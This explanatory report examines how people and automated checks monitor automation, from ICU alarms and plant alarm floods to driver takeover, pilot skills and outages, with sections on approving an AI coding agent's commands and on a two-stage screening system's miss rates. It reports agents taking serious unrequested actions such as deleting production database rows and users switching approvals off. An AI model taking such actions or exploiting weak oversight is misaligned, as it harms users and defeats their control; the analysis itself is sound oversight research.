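| | System blocked | System allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the screening system could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the screening system alone, but 76 points more than a person alone.

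The table also suggests that the two protections did not fail independently. People blocked 15% of the commands that the system caught but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were evidently hard for both, perhaps because they looked more ordinary. Multiplying the two miss rates, as in a layer of protection analysis, would predict that 9.5% of commands get past both, but 10.4% did. The difference is small because people added so little protection. They failed to block 86% of the commands, far more than the 10% failure rate that process engineers conventionally assume.

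Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the system's rate stayed level. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start. The post does not show that session length alone caused the fall.

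Even taken at face value, the figures differ from Turan's assumptions. The share that Anthropic's testers caught fell by about 12 points over some 50 requests, but even early in a session it was below the 20% Turan assumed as the minimum for a tired reviewer. If engineers at work are similar, showing them fewer commands will help much less than his model predicts, because most misses happen before fatigue sets in.

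Engineers at work might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects, had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, and had less reason to know which files mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and Anthropic reports that its ordinary users approve 97% of requests.

The comparison with the screening system also needs caution. Anthropic sells the system, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The system specifically targets destructive and irreversible actions, so a test made up of obvious examples suits it well. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the system or the testers blocked. Without a count of these false alarms, readers can't calculate d′, and a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low human figure doesn't depend on any of this, but it still needs replication by researchers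 with no commercial interest in the result.

### How far laboratory tasks resemble real work

Mackworth's watchers had to catch a signal that soon disappeared. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch (the "vigilance decrement") if the signals remain visible. Approval requests and faulty code both stay on the screen, so the decrement should matter more to someone watching live video from a vehicle than to someone approving commands. If Anthropic's testers did get worse as their sessions went on, a more likely reason is that they had seen dozens of harmless requests and come to expect another.

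People who monitor real systems also tend to watch several things at once, and experiments on the effect have had mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one in which people watched three displays and their detection declined from the first signal onward. In others, people watched six to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed many signals. Operators in a control room with many displays may therefore detect signals poorly throughout a shift, even if their performance doesn't decline.

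Measuring performance precisely can make a task less realistic. Researchers need false alarms to calculate sensitivity reliably, so some design tasks that provoke them. The vigilance researcher Harry Jerison objected that real watchers make few false alarms and that provoking more might remove what researchers wanted to study. Laboratory signals are also far more frequent than many real failures. Thirty dangerous commands an hour would be extraordinary in practice, and Wolfe's results suggest that people would miss a larger share if there were only one a month.

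Low stakes could bias the results the other way. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the consequences were serious. That is plausible, and a reason not to apply the 13.6% directly to engineers who work on their own company's systems. But people also miss things when the stakes are high. Radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare, and wartime radar observers missed submarines that were hunting Allied ships.

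## Alarm, override and approval records from daily operations

Hospitals, process plants and software companies keep records of people who monitor automation every day, and some of these records cover millions of alarms. In experiments, by contrast, people monitor automation for an hour or two and know that researchers are studying them.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an automatic check looks for a fault that is present in one of every 1,000 checks. It detects 95% of faults, but it also raises an alarm on 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and it catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900 checks, so 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

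Even if the check caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would still be 2%. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.5% of harmless checks, would raise it to 16%. Making the process more reliable would make alarms less trustworthy unless someone also adjusted the check. If faults became ten times rarer, only 0.2% of alarms would be real.

Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed faults. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the two-stage system that screens the actions of the company's coding agent. The first stage, a quick filter, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. The second stage examines only the flagged actions, and it cut false alarms to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in a small test set of 52. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in 100 of the first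 stage's alarms would be real, compared with about one in six after the second stage.

### Alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The paper reports 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Dividing by all 77 beds gives 160, so the higher figure presumably counts only occupied beds.

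Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warn of a dangerous heart rhythm. They compared each alarm with all seven of the patient's ECG signals and, where available, with blood pressure. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart is false if the blood pressure shows that the heart is still beating. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false.

Accuracy varied greatly by type. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, by a colleague of Drew's, reports that 3.3% of the alarms for a slow ventricular rhythm were correct, compared with 68.7% of those for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. A nurse who assumed that 89% of the alarms of each of the six types were false would be most wrong about ventricular fibrillation, which is one of the deadliest.

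A true alarm may also need no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too brief to warrant treatment, leaving about 12 for longer episodes.

Part of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer's default alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, was a silent message, but the hospital had added a beep. Patients with permanent atrial fibrillation set it off repeatedly. The hospital had also lowered the threshold for a high heart rate warning from 150 beats a minute to 130.

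Smaller studies found similar proportions. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes one in which 86% of 2,942 alarms over 298 hours were false, 6% were true but irrelevant, and 8% were true and clinically significant. In another, summarised in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, the staff of a children's unit logged 2,176 alarms in a week. They judged 68% false, had set off 26% themselves while handling patients or equipment, and changed the treatment after 5%. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that under 23% of intensive care alarms call for action. The range from 5% to 23% partly reflects different definitions, since a nurse can act on an alarm without changing the treatment.

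These counts don't measure how often staff missed a real alarm. On that question, Drew and colleagues cite a single death, reported in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The case is evidence of a real danger, but a single death isn't enough to estimate how common it is.

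### Overridden prescribing alerts

Prescribing software records how doctors respond to its warnings. When a doctor orders a drug that might interact with another, the program displays a warning, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. Hospitals can therefore calculate an override rate, but many overrides are correct. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may already have arranged blood tests that would reveal a problem.

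If only one warning in 20 called for a different prescription, a doctor who overrode 95% of them might be making no mistakes, but a doctor who overrode the same share without reading them would miss nearly every warning that mattered. A pharmacist would have to check a sample of overridden warnings against the patients' records to tell the two apart.

### Alarm limits in process plants

The process industries have agreed on how many alarms one operator should receive. The best-known limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide by a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines them for large plants with a central control room:

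| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The 1% target allows 88 hours of flooding a year. The limit on the average alarm rate is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. It is an estimate of workload and was not derived from how many alarms operators miss.

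A plant operator is supposed to handle no more than one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. A single intensive care bed in San Francisco produced more than that. The comparison is rough, because a nurse can deal with many bedside alarms at a glance.

Real plants often exceed the limit. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) gives an industry average of two to four alarms every ten minutes. According to an account quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, operators at an Esso plant handled at least 300 to 400 alarms a day, or about two or three every ten minutes. But during one incident, Esso's investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

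Averages can also hide the periods when a plant is unstable, which matter most because operators hardly need alarms when it is stable. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that in these periods a poor alarm system can lead operators to abandon the alarms and look for the cause of the problem by other means.

The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had such a flood before an explosion on 24 July 1994. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours beforehand. Even at the lowest rate that now counts as a flood, that would be about 300 alarms. The staff had far longer to respond than most operators in an emergency, but the alarms that should have directed them to the fault distracted them instead. Human Factors 101 reports that an HSE-commissioned study of the chemical and power industries, published in 1998, found that similar alarm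 problems were widespread.

In a laboratory study, *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. asked people to pick out real alarms from a stream in which a new alarm appeared every one, four or eight seconds. Real alarms made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total. The speed affected how many real alarms people detected, but the share of real alarms did not. Wolfe's baggage experiments found that rarity had a large effect, but they compared 1% with 50%. Raising the share of real alarms from 2% to 10% may therefore do little for detection unless the alarms also come more slowly.

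Useless alarms are hard to count because operators disagree about which ones are useless. Plants often ask operators to rate each alarm on a five-point scale from "action" to "nuisance". Atkinson tested this questionnaire on qualified operators in a realistic simulator, where everyone in an exercise received the same alarms in the same order. For one alarm, five of the 13 operators said it required action, three said it required a check, four just noted it and one called it a nuisance. In the two exercises, agreement scored 0.18 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

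The nurses in San Francisco agreed on 95% of alarms, although that figure is not corrected for chance agreement. They used a detailed protocol and judged only whether an alarm was true. Whether an alarm is useful also depends on what the operator already knows and plans to do. Figures based on a check of the signals are therefore more reliable than those based on staff opinion, but they don't measure how many alarms were useful.

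### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. Its analysts review alerts from software that scans an enormous number of events. Almost all of these events are harmless, so false alarms are an even greater problem than in a hospital.

Suppose a company logs ten million events a day and ten of them belong to an attack. The software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless events. Analysts still receive about 1,009 alerts a day, and over 99% of them are false. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take about 84 hours a day, more than ten analysts could cover in eight-hour shifts. An attack often triggers several alerts, though, so an analyst who dismisses one may still catch the attack from a later one.

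Security records are also harder to verify than medical ones, because an intruder can stay hidden for months, while a stopped heart soon becomes obvious. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert as a false alarm, the centre's statistics will count it as one, making the software look worse and the analyst look better. Companies that sell tools for sorting alerts also publish alert counts, and they benefit if the problem looks large. For an independent count, outside reviewers would need to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts without knowing what the first analyst had decided.

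### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic has a similar commercial interest in the approval records of Claude Code, its coding agent, which it published to support its screening system. In the August 2026 announcement that also described its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of requests. It had reported 93% in an earlier post. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, but it also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

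The rise from 93% to 97% means rejections fell by more than half, but users did not necessarily become less careful. Anthropic does not say which users or period either figure covers, and newer models may propose fewer commands that people object to.

The contrast with plans is also weaker than it looks. A user may reject a sensible plan because they prefer another design, which wastes little because no work has been done yet. The commands that follow usually carry out a plan the user has already accepted. Even so, a user who rejected 3% of single commands at random would still reject at least one in 78% of sessions with 50 requests.

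The records of users' settings are more worrying. Users can write allow-rules, which let certain commands run without a request for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, which control the computer directly. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow, such as one that lets a code formatter run. Others allow any program in a language such as Python. A user may have written such a rule only to run some tests, but it permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

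Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have one of these broad language rules, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, but if they are shares of users with rules, about 24% of active users did. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips all permission requests.

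Approval fatigue can permanently remove a protection if it leads a user to set a broad allow-rule. A tired user who approves one command without reading it may still read the next, but commands covered by the rule run without further approval. Anthropic's screening system therefore ignores such rules while it is running.

### Do experienced users watch less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, as Blockchain News reported. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user.

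One explanation is that users grow tired of approving harmless commands and switch the requests off, much as nurses silence an alarm. The other is that they learn a better way to supervise. Instead of checking each step, they watch the overall direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong, as a manager does with an employee who has proved competent.

The rise in interruptions favours the second explanation, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. But some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections, since a user who has switched approvals off can no longer reject a bad command and can stop it only by interrupting. If experienced users also give the agent longer tasks, each turn offers more occasions to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who stopped after ten. Anthropic notes that the default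 settings required approval for every action, so part of the shift may be users changing the settings to suit their preferences.

Switching approvals off and watching the agent's work as a whole is reasonable when the work can be undone, but much harder to defend otherwise. If the agent takes a wrong approach to a piece of code, a user who notices ten minutes later can restore the earlier version, but if it deletes a production database, the damage is done before anyone can interrupt. Users might lose less protection than they think in either case, because Anthropic's testers blocked only about one dangerous command in seven when asked.

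### How to measure inattention

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention because dangerous commands are rare, which is also why most alarms are false. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100%. No company could reliably tell the two apart by their approval rates. Reviewers with the same approval rate can also differ in how well they catch dangerous commands. If two reviewers each approve 97% of 1,000 commands, one might reject the dangerous command and 29 harmless ones, while the other rejects 30 at random and has a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

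The most direct way to measure attention is to mix known dangerous commands, or seeded faults, into the approval requests, as Turan suggests. A company needs around 100 seeded faults to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points, so it would have to pool the results of a team. Seeding too many would make dangerous commands less rare, which could make the engineers more alert than usual. As in Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate means little without a count of the harmless requests that people reject.

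Review time is easier to record, but it can prove only that a review was careless. An engineer who approves a long command in half a second cannot have read it, but one who takes five minutes may have been studying it or doing something else.

The third measure is later harm. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with Anthropic's screening system.

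Unlike the tester experiment, this comparison uses real work, but the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions include more opportunities for serious harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag many sessions in which the screening system had already blocked the harmful action, those sessions would lower the screening system's percentage without showing that it was safer overall. A fairer test would randomly assign users to one of the two arrangements and count serious harm across all their sessions.

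## Studies of takeover, manual skill and backup procedures

When a monitor misses a fault, or detects one that the automation cannot handle, the outcome depends on the fallback, which may be a person who takes control, a backup system, a manual procedure or a safe stop. Researchers and operators have tested all four, often in easier conditions than those of a real failure.

### How quickly drivers take over

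Much of the evidence on takeover comes from driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or uses a phone. Then an obstacle appears or a warning sounds, and researchers time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants.

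These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Part of the spread reflects how much time drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In the most urgent situations, such as a collision eight seconds away or less, takeover took 2.25 seconds on average, compared with 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors and adjust their seat first, so a slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one.

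Comparisons within the same study isolate individual causes better:

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Warning by sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
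| Driver could anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, type of warning and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. Reviews also differ on how much a warning helps. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who got a warning took control 0.58 seconds sooner, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 64.7% reduction in take-over time.

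The published takeover times are optimistic because participants benefited from practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many had just practiced a takeover. A car owner might get a first takeover request after months of uneventful driving.

Averages also do not show the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. If takeover times averaged three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2% of drivers would need more than seven seconds. The true share could be higher, because the published averages leave out drivers who never reacted. Only five of the studies used a real car.

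### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Many of these studies treat a takeover as complete once the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A startled driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. In some experiments, drivers given little time to take over reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

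Drivers take much longer to regain steady control. Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds measured how well drivers kept their position in the lane after a simulated car handed the driving back to them. In *Transition to manual* (2014), they reported that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

Earlier reviewers suggested that a fully distracted driver needs more than seven seconds' notice, or that ten seconds is adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a figure because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages provide little information about those cases.

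An engineer who takes over from an AI agent seldom has to act within seconds, but the takeover has the same two stages. The engineer might acknowledge an alert within a minute, which corresponds to touching the wheel, and then need an hour to work out what the agent has already changed. A company that measures only the time to acknowledge alerts would not know whether its fallback works.

### What airline pilots retain

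People who take over also need the skill to do the work themselves. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All had learned to fly without automation, but only two still practised at least sometimes without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.

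Without either aid, the pilots still flew fairly well. As they approached the airport area, they left their assigned course on one of 48 occasions, missed an assigned speed by more than ten knots on seven, and missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five. With the autopilot on, the figures were zero, four and one.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally follows the route for them. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the old radio equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

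Casner's team also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings and made instruments give false readings. Every pilot noticed a problem when all the airspeed readings were wrong, but 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow or climb until the stall warning went off. Eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because airline training repeats a few familiar failures.

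Bainbridge expected both physical skill and knowledge to fade, and in these pilots knowledge had faded far more. Casner's team suspected that pilots lose it when they stop following what the automation is doing. During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). That fits the explanation, but pilots who navigate badly for some other reason might also let their minds wander more.

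The study has no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The copilot was a member of the research team who carried out routine tasks but, unlike a real copilot, did not point out mistakes. Even so, the pattern is a warning for companies that plan to have engineers take over from AI agents, because engineers may still remember how to type the commands after losing the habit of keeping track of the system.

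### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A study of Polish doctors appeared to show that skill can fade within months. Doctors use colonoscopy to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off according to the date.

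In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

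But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, 74% more than in the first. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they look for growths, so they could not check whether doctors had begun to hurry. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over.

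Randomised trials had found that such AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. In Poland, the rate with AI was 25.3%, no better than the doctors' earlier rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. A heavier workload that lowered detection with and without AI would also produce this pattern.

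In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless if hospitals schedule regular practice without AI and measure performance both with and without it. Their recommendation is sensible whatever caused the fall, but doing other parts of the examination better does not make up for missing an adenoma when AI is unavailable. In a reply printed alongside the letter, three of the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

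A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in detection without AI among 4,712 matched patients. It followed a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them, whereas in the Polish study the centres with the highest rates fell furthest. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the Polish study is the only direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI. That study justifies measuring unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI caused the loss.

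### Programs that fail on the same inputs

A backup system may fail on the same cases as the system it replaces. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to prevent this by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program, assuming that different people would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

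Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed at once on some inputs. Certain inputs were hard to handle correctly, so programmers got them wrong even though they had never discussed the task.

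A second version still helped. In the experiment, an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If the versions had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million.

AI models also often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A company that backs up one AI agent with another from a different developer should expect some benefit, but much less than if the two agents failed independently.

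### Generators, gateways and restores

American nuclear plants keep unusually good records of their emergency diesel generators. According to Eide and colleagues' *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), a generator fails to start on about 0.5% of attempts, fails in its first hour of running about 0.3% of the time, and then fails about 0.08% of the time in each later hour. This adds up to roughly 2.6% over 24 hours, and a test that starts the generator and runs it for an hour covers less than a third of that risk.

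Microsoft's backup arrangements contributed to a worldwide outage on 12 and 13 November 2026. The company runs two independent gateway systems of different designs to carry traffic for Microsoft 365, its package of email and office software, so that services can switch from one to the other. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the messaging service Teams switched to the gateway that supports the email service Exchange Online about 15 hours before the outage, which Microsoft describes as a normal operation. An unrelated problem had already put nearly 14% of that gateway's server capacity out of service, which would have been harmless on its own.

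The extra load and missing capacity together triggered a defect that had been in the software since July. Servers stopped responding and failed their automatic health checks, so they dropped out of service. Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline* describes how their traffic then moved to the remaining servers and overloaded them too. A rule that removes unresponsive servers works well when one machine breaks, but it makes matters worse when the cause is too much traffic.

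Microsoft had tested the software under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. The defect had also gone undetected during three months of trouble-free service worldwide.

Backups can fail without anyone noticing. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted the company's main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database. The program sent warning emails, but the mail system rejected them. A trial restore would have exposed the problem. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier. It lost later changes to the database, including new projects, comments and user accounts,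 but not users' code repositories.

### Hospitals without their record system

When a hospital's electronic records become unavailable, staff are supposed to switch to paper forms, telephone calls and printed copies of important information. Dean Sittig, Daniel Gonzalez and Hardeep Singh surveyed 50 American health care institutions for *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity* (2014). Of these, 96% had an unplanned outage in the previous three years, and 70% had one lasting more than eight hours. Three institutions reported that outages had injured patients.

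In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) searched 80,381 reports of safety events and found 76 that explicitly involved an outage. Almost half concerned laboratory tests, often because staff mixed up patients or a result did not reach the right person. In 46% of the 76 reports, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or the hospital had none. Only 28% indicated that staff had carried out the procedure successfully.

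These percentages are not failure rates, because a ward that switched smoothly to paper would have had nothing to report. In the 28% of cases where staff followed the procedure, a safety event still occurred, so better compliance alone would not have prevented those events.

### Counters, telephones and postponed deadlines

The Microsoft outage lasted about 24 hours, and organisations coped very differently without the service. Microsoft said the outage was unrelated to a cyberattack or AI agents, according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026).

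Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes several responses. In Hamilton, New Zealand, residents could still pay bills at the city council's counter but not online. England's NHS Supply Chain, which delivers hospital supplies, kept its warehouses and lorries running. Its suppliers could use a separate web portal and staff could telephone customers, although incoming orders and some patient referral forms were delayed. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines nationwide for both days because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents.

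Counters and telephones worked because they did not depend on the failed service and were still staffed. A council that had closed its counter to save money would not have had that fallback. Nobody has published how many payments or orders these channels handled, so it is unclear whether they could have handled the full volume for a week.

### Why restarting is hazardous

After Microsoft began to recover, Hamilton's council kept its online services closed over the weekend, checked them and brought them back one at a time, finishing by Monday afternoon. Such caution is reasonable, because after an outage it is unclear what state unfinished work is in.

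Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital's AI agent orders medical supplies just before the connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the order was lost. If the agent orders again, the hospital may get two shipments, but if it does nothing and the order was lost, the hospital gets none.

If half of 200 such orders had reached the supplier, resending them all would create 100 duplicates, and cancelling them all on the hospital's side would leave 100 real needs unmet, so someone has to find out which orders the supplier received.

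The usual engineering remedy is to give each intended action its own number. The supplier's software keeps a list of the numbers it has processed. When a number arrives a second time, the software returns the original result instead of placing another order. Engineers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

This protection has gaps. The supplier may delete old numbers before a long outage ends. An agent that restarts the task from the beginning may create a new number for the same order. An order that an employee places by telephone during the outage may have no number. A manual procedure that works well can therefore make the restart more dangerous, because people complete work that the agent still lists as unfinished. The original approval may also be out of date, for example if the hospital has since spent the money elsewhere.

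Retries can also prolong an outage. If a request passes through three layers of software and each makes up to three attempts, one order can produce 27 requests. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reported Microsoft's warning during the November outage that restarted services could stop responding again once traffic returned. Microsoft therefore restored service gradually and checked stability at each stage, which made the recovery slower but less likely to fail.

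### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a safe fallback when no harm results while the system is idle. A stopped factory saw is harmless, and an email-sorting program can usually wait until morning. But an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a patient on a ventilator cannot wait for the machine to restart.

Many systems are somewhere in between. Control rods halt a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still gives off about 7% of its previous heat at first and about 0.5% a day later. In a large reactor, that 0.5% is about 15 megawatts, so cooling has to continue. When a trading program stops sending orders, the firm using it still holds whatever the program bought, and the price may fall.

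Whether a stop is safe can also depend on where it happens and how many systems stop together. One robotaxi waiting at the kerb causes no trouble, but hundreds waiting in junctions can block ambulances. After a collision, one robotaxi injured a pedestrian further by pulling over. Brazil's courts could stop safely because the body that suspended the filings also had authority over the deadlines. A hospital can postpone some operations, but patients can still get sicker while they wait.

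An AI agent that halts halfway through a task can leave records in a state no one intended. If it is moving customer records from one database to another, some may end up in both and others in neither. A single database can avoid this by treating a group of changes as one transaction, which it either completes or reverses. But an agent often works across several companies' systems, and reversing a change in one does not recall an email or a payment sent through another. For such work, the designers have to choose points where the agent can stop, and let it finish its current step first.

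### What operators test under realistic load

American nuclear plants run each emergency generator for 24 hours at or near full load about once every 18 to 24 months, which tests for failures that appear only after hours of running. Hospitals follow a less demanding standard, NFPA 110, which requires a monthly 30-minute run at 30% or more of the generator's rated load and a four-hour run every three years. A hospital generator could pass every monthly test and still overheat several hours into a long power cut.

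Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, so their fallback is tested far more than most, although Casner's results suggest that the usual exercises are too familiar. Ordinary drivers get no such practice before they have to take over from a partly automated car. Microsoft's services switch between gateways in normal operation, which realistically tests the switch itself, but not whether it works with a seventh of the servers missing.

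Many downtime procedures and restore plans get even less testing. A hospital may have paper forms that its newest nurses have never used, and a company can make backups every night without ever restoring one. Planned maintenance is an easy time to try both, although staff who know the date will be better prepared than in a real outage.

Eurasia Review proposes a test that a customer could demand before buying an AI agent. The vendor simulates an order that the supplier accepts without sending a confirmation. An employee checks the order by telephone, and the vendor then reconnects the agent. The agent passes if the hospital ends up with exactly one authorised order and the next shift can work out what happened. To make the test realistic, the customer should run it with hundreds of unfinished orders and no more staff than on an ordinary night.

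## Accident investigations in aviation, air traffic control, finance and power

Accidents include failures that nobody thought of when planning drills. Investigators with access to logs, recordings and staff can often reconstruct to the second how a rule, its monitors and the fallback affected one another.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

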